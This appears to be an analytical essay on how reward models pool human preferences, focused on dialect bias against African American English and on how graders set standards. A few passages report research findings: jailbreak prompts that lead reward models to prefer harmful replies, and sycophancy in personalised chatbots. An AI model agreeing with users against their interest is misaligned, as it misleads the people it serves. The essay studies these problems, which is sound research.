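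Real reward models only approximate the Borda count, because the weights that set one reply's score also affect every other reply's. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple linear reward model can rank two replies in the wrong order even when every labeller agrees on them. Developers also don't have to use this rule. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) construct loss functions that correspond to other voting rules.

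### What the impossibility results imply

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with at least three options, no voting rule based on rankings can always meet four reasonable conditions. The rule must produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences and not simply follow one person. The order it gives any two options must also depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Borda count breaks this last condition, which is why the order of the formal and relaxed replies changed when the AAE reply was removed.

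*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) uses the theorem to argue that no way of combining preferences is neutral, but concedes that the theorem's formal conditions do not carry over directly to reward models. The modest version of the argument is right, since a developer who pools preferences has chosen a voting rule that somebody could reasonably object to. But the theorem does not imply that all rules are equally bad, and it does not apply to a choice between just two replies, where majority rule meets all the conditions. In the two-reply example, the dialect reply lost because fewer people wanted it and training then enlarged the difference.

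A related problem is the Condorcet cycle, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) works through a cycle in which each majority is two thirds. To fit these preferences, a reward model would have to score A 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A, which no three numbers can do. The best fit gives all three the same reward, which seems a decent answer to a three-way tie.

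*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible replies grows. One cycle among thousands of replies rules out a perfect fit, but a reward model could still predict most choices well. Dong and colleagues add that a model's ability to tell replies apart also matters. If its internal representation could not distinguish AAE from SAE, it would score the two alike. That would avoid a conflict over dialect, but the scores couldn't satisfy anyone who preferred one dialect to the other.

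### Majority votes on real labels

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied what a majority vote removes from HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers had labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. They disagreed about 950 posts in the test set. In 405 of those cases (42.6%), all three thought the post was at least offensive but disagreed about whether it was hateful.

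Labellers also marked the words that led to their decision. In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, the marked words overlapped by at least half. These labellers seem to have noticed the same words but applied different thresholds, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of these splits.

Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three classifiers. One learned from majority labels, one learned from the proportions of labels, and one had a separate output for each of 106 labellers and averaged those outputs to classify each post. All three matched the majority label on 80–83% of the undisputed posts but only 55–58% of the disputed ones.

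The study treats that drop as the problem to fix, which is odd for an argument about minority views, since a classifier that always chose the minority label would score zero on disputed posts. A more telling result is that only 29–31% of predictions on disputed posts matched a minority label, however the classifier was trained. Keeping individual labels during training made almost no difference once the last step averaged them again, but it did reduce overconfidence. When the classifiers were wrong about a post on the border between hateful and offensive, average confidence was 71% for the majority-label version and 50% for the per-labeller version.

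In other cases, people accept several answers. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. Malaya gained independence in 1957, but Malaysia, which includes Sabah and Sarawak, dates from 1963, so either year can be a sensible answer. In the study, 20 Malaysians judged replies to 107 prompts about local issues such as religion and the use of Malay at work. Each prompt had three replies, judged by three people who could accept any number of them. For 79% of prompts, at least two replies had majority support.

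That figure is less striking than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all replies. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. A reward model would also give two equally acceptable replies similar scores, rather than discard all but the winner as Chua and colleagues assume in their analysis. Their better point is that labellers asked "Which is better?" have to choose between 1957 and 1963, while labellers asked "Is this acceptable?" can accept both.

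### Predicting a spread of scores

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each reply, so it can distinguish a reply everyone finds mediocre from one that some people love and others hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some labellers chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on both kinds of choice without marking which was which.

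The researchers then tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply for 25% of them. One type of distributional model did so for 32% when judged by its average score, but for only 13% when the researchers used a score near the bottom of each reply's predicted range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The improvement on jailbreaks came from using the low score, since predicting a range but still using the average led the model to prefer harmful replies more often.

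A cautious scoring rule makes sense for jailbreaks because some of the labels identify real harm. Applied to dialect, the same rule would lower the score of any reply that a few labellers strongly dislike, which could easily include replies in African American English (AAE).

Comparisons alone also can't show how widely opinions of a reply vary. If those opinions follow a bell curve, a 76% win rate fits an average difference of 0.71 with a combined spread of 1 just as well as a difference of 7.1 with a spread of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds rough quality labels to determine the scores. But a bell curve may be the wrong shape. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), repeated human ratings often form separate clusters, and a model that can predict several peaks does so more often for replies that people disagree about.

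### Choosing a jury

In jury learning, a model predicts how each individual labeller would rate a text, and the developer chooses whose predicted votes count. If people who prefer dialect made up half the jury in the two-reply example, the standard reply would win 55% of the votes instead of 76%. With $\beta = 0.2$, the chatbot would give the standard reply 73% of the time instead of 99.7%.

But developers usually choose jurors by demographic group, because they rarely know people's tastes in advance. Suppose AAE speakers fill half the seats, but only half of them prefer dialect replies and the rest share the majority's taste. The standard reply would then win 72.5% of the votes and appear 99.2% of the time. A jury that looks balanced would change almost nothing, because the developer treated AAE speakers as if they all wanted the same thing. Real groups can be at least this divided, as Chance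 and colleagues' Black labellers were over the n-word.

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compares jury learning with other ways of predicting individual ratings on five datasets. Jury learning was often among the second-best methods but did much worse on toxicity, the largest dataset. The paper's own model, which sends each rating through parts of the network that specialize in different demographic groups, did best there. On a dataset of safety ratings, where demographics predicted little, a language model with no such structure did better. These comparisons measure how well each method predicts each person's rating, not whether the resulting verdicts are fairer.

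Jury learning also needs demographic data, which many datasets lack. Muhumuza and colleagues could not try it on HateXplain because that data was missing. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a way to build potential jurors from labellers' choices alone, by treating each labeller's reward as a weighted mix of a few shared ones, but the developer still has to decide who sits on the jury.

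### Protecting the worst-off group

Another approach gives each group its own reward and trains the chatbot to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. In the two-reply example, if each group's less-liked reply has a reward of zero, the majority gains 2.20 from a standard reply and the minority gains 1.39 from a dialect one. If we ignore the penalty for drift, the two groups are equally satisfied when the chatbot gives the standard reply 39% of the time. That percentage doesn't depend on group size, so it would be the same if the minority were 1% of users.

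The choice of zero can change the result, and preference data cannot justify it, because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. Adding 10 to both of the majority's rewards leaves its choices the same, but the minority is now always worse off, so the chatbot should always use dialect. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, under weak conditions, only a weighted average of the groups' rewards ranks replies the same way for every set of rewards that fits the data.

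*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) uses simulated preferences to test MaxMin-RLHF, a method meant to protect the worst-off group. In one dialogue test, the minority made up 1% of the data, and the method's replies had a win rate of 33% by the minority's standards. A version that shared more information between the groups reached 34%. The majority had the lower average score in that test, so protecting the worst-off group would not necessarily help the minority.

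### Separate rewards for groups or users

If a chatbot knows which group a user belongs to, it doesn't have to settle on one mixture for everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that adapts to a user's groups, even when the groups overlap, and tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. They measured distortion, the satisfaction a group would get from its best fixed choice divided by what it actually got. For the worst-served group, this averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which looks for replies that people prefer to any rival's. (In the two-reply example without a penalty, Nash learning would always choose the standard reply.)

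The method needs a list of groups before training and each user's group membership afterwards. Its guarantees apply to a group's average and are strongest when members share a favourite, so they don't protect a user whose taste differs from the group's.

A developer could instead infer groups from people's choices. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) did this and reduced the accuracy difference between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points. The evidence is weak because the 60 raters were simulated and programmed to prefer concise, detailed or technical replies.

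Personalised rewards go further and fit the individual. Poddar, Wan and colleagues developed one such method in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) because averaging serves some subgroups badly. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalised systems on LaMP, a benchmark for personalisation, but names filter bubbles and manipulation as risks. A chatbot that learns what pleases a user may learn to agree with them. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) notes that sycophancy was among the main failures in tests of personalisation on ten leading models, including some cases where agreeing with the user was harmful.

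Personalising the reward removes the averaging across people but not the amplification. In the two-reply example, the minority wanted the standard reply one time in five. With a reward fitted only to them and $\beta = 0.2$, they would get it about one time in a thousand. Personalising for new users is even harder, because the chatbot has only a few of their messages. If it assumed that users who write in AAE want replies in AAE, it would be wrong about many of them.

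## Ways to handle a standard that is disputed

Every way of combining labellers' preferences favours somebody's standard, so a developer may as well choose one deliberately. Teachers and examiners faced this choice long before chatbots, and their arguments apply well here.

### One declared standard

A developer can pick a standard, publish it and enforce it everywhere. One reason to do this is that more people understand standard varieties than local dialects, as Milroy argues. Another is that outsiders can challenge a written rule more easily than a hidden one.

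The rule has to be more specific than "good English". A usable guideline might read, "Apply the grammar of SAE. Accept British spelling. Accept *they* for one person." Guidelines grow quickly as they settle more questions that people could answer differently. Röttger and colleagues mention that Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages when a whistleblower shared them in 2021. Labellers need training and time to apply anything that long. Röttger and colleagues also recommend a varied group of labellers even when everyone applies the same rule, because no rule covers every case and people use their own judgement for the rest.

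Publishing a standard doesn't justify it. If a company announced that its graders mark down African American English in every reply, a user who asked for African American English would still get a worse reply.

### The same dispute in schools

In 1974 the Conference on College Composition and Communication, an association of American college writing teachers, adopted the resolution *Students' Right to Their Own Language*. It affirmed students' right to "the dialects of their nurture" and described the claim that any dialect is unacceptable as one social group's attempt to dominate another. The background statement published with it was milder and left room for teaching standard English. It treated edited American English as something students could add to the forms they already had, and it distinguished helping a student write that variety from punishing the student for using another.

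Lisa Delpit made the best-known case for teaching the standard in *The Silenced Dialogue* (1988). Schools and employers reward certain ways of speaking and writing, and children whose families have power learn these at home. Other children need someone to tell them the rules. Delpit, a Black educator, thought that progressive teachers who avoided explicit instruction, often out of respect for their students, were keeping those students out. But she also wanted teachers to value the language students brought with them and to explain that the rules are arbitrary and reflect who holds power.

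Many schools settled on a compromise in which every dialect is legitimate but the standard is "appropriate" for school and work. Nelson Flores and Jonathan Rosa attack this in *Undoing Appropriateness* (2015). They argue that it keeps the old hierarchy of speakers, since the same people always have to adapt. They also make the more radical claim that listeners may hear a racialized speaker's English as deficient even when it follows the standard. If so, learning the standard won't bring the access that Delpit hoped for. Mire and colleagues draw on the same line of work, which calls such a listener the "white listening subject".

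A dispute over the word *delve* gives Flores and Rosa some support. In 2024 the American investor Paul Graham posted that *delve* in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Ugwuanyi collects replies from people who had learned such words as formal English at school, including one who recalled that many pupils were flogged for using the vernacular. These people had learned the standard their schools required, and a reader treated their use of it as evidence of cheating.

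Some commentators blamed ChatGPT's frequent use of *delve* on Nigerian workers who had helped to train it. Ugwuanyi checked a corpus of online news and found *delve into* most often in Asian varieties such as Malaysian and Indian English, and Nigerian English was not among the leaders. The theory was about business English rather than news, so this doesn't quite refute it. Instructing an LLM judge to mark down "AI-sounding" words would build Graham's reaction into every score.

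The two sides are less opposed on automated graders than on classrooms. Delpit's argument supports a standard that students know about and can learn, but not a penalty inside a reward model, because users never see the score and so learn nothing from it. Flores and Rosa's point about listeners is weaker for a grader that receives only text, since a paragraph in fluent SAE looks much the same whoever wrote it. The point is stronger when the grader also has the writer's name or voice. Their objection to "appropriateness" applies directly to any rubric that rewards a "professional tone" without specifying which profession.

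### Scoring only what the task requires

A developer can avoid much of this argument by leaving dialect out of scores that have nothing to do with it. To do this, the developer lists the features that count for each kind of task. Labellers then score content and language separately, and the developer uses the language score only for tasks where language counts. A cover letter needs both scores, while an answer to a question about a burn needs only the content score and some check that the user can understand it.

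Instructing an LLM judge to ignore style did not stop it from marking down informal essays, so the separation may have to come from training. Wu and colleagues trained reward models to give paraphrases similar scores, and found that these models also coped better with other kinds of rewording. A developer could try the same thing with dialect by adding a term to the usual loss:

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}) + \lambda\left[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\right]^2$$

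Here $y$ is a reply in SAE, $y'$ is the same reply in AAE, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the loss weighs the gap between their scores. With $\lambda = 1$, a gap of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the loss and a gap of 0.1 adds 0.01. Both replies answer the same prompt, so the new term penalizes the gap that affects a chatbot's training.

The method can fail if the developer also applies the extra term to cover letters, because the reward model will then learn to ignore whether a text is in standard English even where the user needs it to be. And if a conversion program wrote the AAE versions, the model may learn to accept only that program's version of AAE.

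A harder problem is that helpfulness is broad. If some users find SAE easier to read, standard grammar is arguably part of helpfulness for them, and someone still has to decide how much it should count.

### What developers have written down

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) asked for replies "with correct spelling, grammar, and punctuation" but did not specify which variety's grammar was correct. It also asked for a professional tone by default, suitable for replies that a user could show to a coworker, teacher or doctor. Both were guidelines, the weakest kind of instruction in the Spec, and context alone could override them. If a user opened with "yooooooooo", the model was supposed to reply "Yo! What's up?"

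In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent, and dropped most of the style rules. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a comparison with the August version by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI deliberately left style, personality and many details of interaction to users' preferences. Under a new principle, the model should follow the social and professional norms of the setting. If those norms allow several reasonable approaches and the user is likely to want a comparison, the model should briefly explain the trade-offs.

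Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the model should approach contested questions objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and should not guess at one from what it thinks the user wants to hear. So a model may pick up a user's tone from context, but it needs an explicit request before adopting a user's politics. This distinction is sensible, but readers can disagree about whether a choice is stylistic or political. For example, some may see writing *they* for an unknown technician as a matter of style, while others see it as a political statement.

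In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) disputes OpenAI's decision to cut a section headed "love humanity" as style guidance, arguing that this was never a stylistic preference. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they are little use in hard cases.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, puts more weight on character and judgement than on rules. On contested political questions, Anthropic wants Claude to offer balanced information, use neutral terms rather than loaded ones and generally not volunteer opinions, but to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Users and businesses that build on Claude can adjust many of its defaults, including its tone. Anthropic also wants Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. That is a reason not to make everyone's English the same, but the constitution contains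 no rule about dialect.

When a policy leaves dialect open, training still shapes how the model treats it, because a grader has to score the replies. Anthropic uses Claude to rank responses for training with the constitution as a guide, so its rankings on dialect will probably reflect habits from Claude's earlier training. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the new version by the need for good judgement in situations that instructions don't address. For dialect, that judgement comes partly from the preference data in which AAE hardly appears.

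A written policy is weak evidence of what a grader enforces. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec and has asked the public where people disagree with it.

### Following the user's variety

If users' preferences are to decide which standard applies, the language variety a user writes in might seem the best guide to those preferences. The study of conversational African American English (AAE) defends this view and argues that models should adapt without being asked. Training models to do this would require preference pairs with good replies in each variety, labellers who speak that variety, and a check on whether the replies sound natural.

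A user who writes in a dialect has not asked for a reply in it. Two examples in OpenAI's 2025 Spec supported opposite responses to such a message. In one, the model was supposed to answer a casual greeting casually. In the other, a user in traditional dress asked on video for dinner recipes, and OpenAI considered it presumptuous to suggest dishes from the culture that the clothes implied. A message in AAE could fall under either example. If the dialect is like a casual tone, the model should reply in AAE, and if it is like the clothes, the model should just answer the question.

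For most written replies the second reading is safer, because many AAE speakers prefer a chatbot to write SAE. The 2026 Spec also seems to favor it. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI warns that a model undermines people's agency if it privately decides what they "really" want. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that the model should not turn a request from one context into a standing preference, and that an inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. Someone who wrote in AAE yesterday but asks for formal English today should therefore get it.

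KIberblick also reports the more useful aim that users should never have to wonder whether personalization made their answer worse. A developer could test this for dialect by asking the same questions in AAE and SAE and having experts compare the answers without knowing which dialect was used for each.

### Leaving the choice to the deployer or the user

OpenAI is the clearest defender of letting other people choose. In March 2026 it argued that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Its 2025 Spec gave developers wide latitude, partly on the theory that developers who impose overly restrictive rules will lose customers.

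To offer a choice of standard, the developer gives the reward model an extra input, training $r(x,y,s)$ instead of $r(x,y)$, where $s$ might be "standard written English required" or "do not mark down dialect". Labellers have to judge the same pair under each standard, since the better answer can change, as it did in the bread example. The developer then has to check that changing $s$ affects only what it should. For example, a user who switches to AAE replies must not get worse medical advice.

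A setting still needs a default, which most people probably never change. The argument from competition also fails when the person being scored is not the customer. A student can't take an exam essay to a rival grader, and a job applicant may not know that a rival grader exists. OpenAI acknowledged a version of this problem in 2025. In one of its examples, a developer instructs the model to oppose affirmative action, and a user who asks about the policy may not know about the instruction.

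Governments can also set a standard as customers. Under a US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, federal agencies must buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. Developers can show compliance by disclosing documents such as system prompts and specifications, which gives them a reason to declare their standards. But the order's example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, so its idea of neutrality is itself one side's position in a political dispute. The order has no provision on dialect. A developer that stopped a reward model from penalizing AAE could defend the change as more accurate measurement, though a hostile official might disagree.

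### Keeping several standards and reporting disagreement

A grader can also give more than one score. An essay might get an 8 for clarity from readers who speak AAE and a 6 from those who don't, instead of a single 7. Descriptive labelling is the natural source for such scores, and Röttger and colleagues defend it for this kind of use.

Capturing a minority view reliably takes many labellers. Suppose a fifth of people hold some view about dialect replies. With five randomly chosen labellers per reply, about a third of replies would have no labeller who holds that view. With 25, this would happen for less than one reply in 200. Even 100 labellers would estimate the share of people who hold the view only to within about 8 percentage points.

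Reporting a split among labellers can also mislead. If they disagree about whether *Sue be singing* is grammatical, it is probably because some of them don't know AAE, and it would be a mistake to present both answers as legitimate standards. Röttger and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell labellers' beliefs from their errors in descriptive labels.

Several verdicts are most useful to a person who can act on them, such as a student revising an essay or a developer evaluating a model. A filter, however, has to either block a post or let it through, and training usually requires a single number. Even with the alternatives to a pooled reward, someone still has to choose the groups or the weights.

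### Giving the decision to the speakers

Mire and colleagues call for work with AAE-speaking communities on how models should treat their language, and Ugwuanyi wants designers to recognize that there are many Englishes. Speakers of a variety have a strong claim to a say in the standard because they know the variety and suffer most of the harm when a grader gets it wrong.

Hiring AAE speakers as labellers may not be enough. Ugwuanyi, drawing on work by Erfani, argues that developers typically instruct annotators to put correctness first, and that annotators then learn to apply a standard that devalues their own speech. This claim is too general, since the published instructions for InstructGPT contain nothing about grammar. But the worry is reasonable, because an AAE speaker who follows someone else's guidelines has no more control over the standard than any other labeller. To influence the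 standard, AAE speakers would have to help write the guidelines.

Speakers also disagree, for instance over whether they want a chatbot to use AAE at all. A panel of speakers would need its own way to settle disputes, and voting would have the same problems there on a smaller scale. Its members might well choose SAE for most replies.

One workable approach is to give speakers of a variety the final say on what is grammatical in it, since they and the linguists who study it are the authorities. Speakers would also have a strong say in when each variety is acceptable, but they would share that decision with other people who have a legitimate interest in it, such as employers who have to read a report and examiners who have to compare candidates.

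### Three cases

The same four questions give quite different answers for different tasks.

| Question | Exam in standard written English | Medical question in AAE | Essay on a divisive moral issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the feature task-relevant? | Yes, for the language mark | The meaning of the AAE forms is, but their difference from SAE isn't | The quality of the argument is, but the side it takes isn't |
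| Is the norm disputed, and by whom? | Educators dispute the requirement more than the rules | Speakers differ over the variety of the reply | The public disputes the issue itself |
| Who bears the cost of a wrong score? | The student | The patient | Writers on the side that the grader disfavours |
| Who may decide? | An accountable exam authority | Clinicians on the content, the user on the variety | The teacher on the criteria, and nobody on the side |

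A student writes in an exam essay, "The city need more buses because people be waiting an hour." If the exam gives 10 marks for argument and 10 for standard written English, *need* and *be waiting* should affect only the second mark. The exam authority has to announce the standard in advance and settle details such as whether a student who leaves the *-s* off twelve verbs has made twelve errors or one. Counting one error seems fairer, because the student has a single rule to learn and the mark would otherwise depend on how many such verbs the essay needs.

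The authority should also run paired essays through the grader and treat any drop in the argument mark as a fault. By Delpit's reasoning, leniency can also harm students, because those who pass without learning the standard may be at a disadvantage later. Flores and Rosa would object to the exam itself. That objection is for whoever is responsible for the schools to consider, because no adjustment to the grader can resolve it.

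A user writes, "My chest be hurting when I take the stairs. What I should do?" In African American English (AAE), habitual *be* means that the pain keeps coming back. A model that reads it as a mistake for *is hurting* may interpret the message as describing a single attack happening now. Either could be serious, but a clinician would want to know which it was. A grader that ignored dialect would miss this difference. It has to interpret the AAE correctly without penalizing the user for it or preferring a simpler answer.

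In an example from Mire and colleagues, a reward model compared two replies to the same request for help with blood test results. It scored the reply that included a caution higher when both were in SAE, but scored the other higher after a program converted both into AAE. The conversion may have garbled the better reply, so the example is a reason to check for a penalty on AAE but doesn't prove one. Clinicians should judge which of two answers is safer, and the reward model should then rank them the same way whether the question came in AAE or SAE. The reply can be in plain SAE unless the user asks for something else, and it shouldn't correct the user's grammar.

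OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec used whether euthanasia should be legal as an example of a question on which the model should give context without taking a stance. It made exceptions for questions such as whether slavery should be legal, which the model should answer plainly. But OpenAI also wanted the model to argue for one side when a user asked it to. Balance is therefore relevant to a direct question but not to a requested argument, and a reward model that always rewarded balance would mark down a good persuasive essay. Even in a balanced answer, the Spec called for giving each view attention in proportion to both its evidence and its acceptance, and acceptance of euthanasia varies widely between countries.

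A student's essay on either side of a disputed question, such as euthanasia, should be able to earn full marks, and a false claim should lose the same marks on both sides. This is hard to check with pairs of essays that differ only in the side they take, because the best arguments for and against euthanasia differ in other ways too. A school could instead have people from both sides mark the same essays. Suppose supporters of euthanasia give an essay in favour 8 and an essay against 6, while opponents give them 6 and 8. An automated grader that gives them 8 and 6 favours the supporters' side. If the opponents had instead given the essay in favour 7 and the essay against 6, the grader's scores would probably reflect a better argument in the essay in favour.
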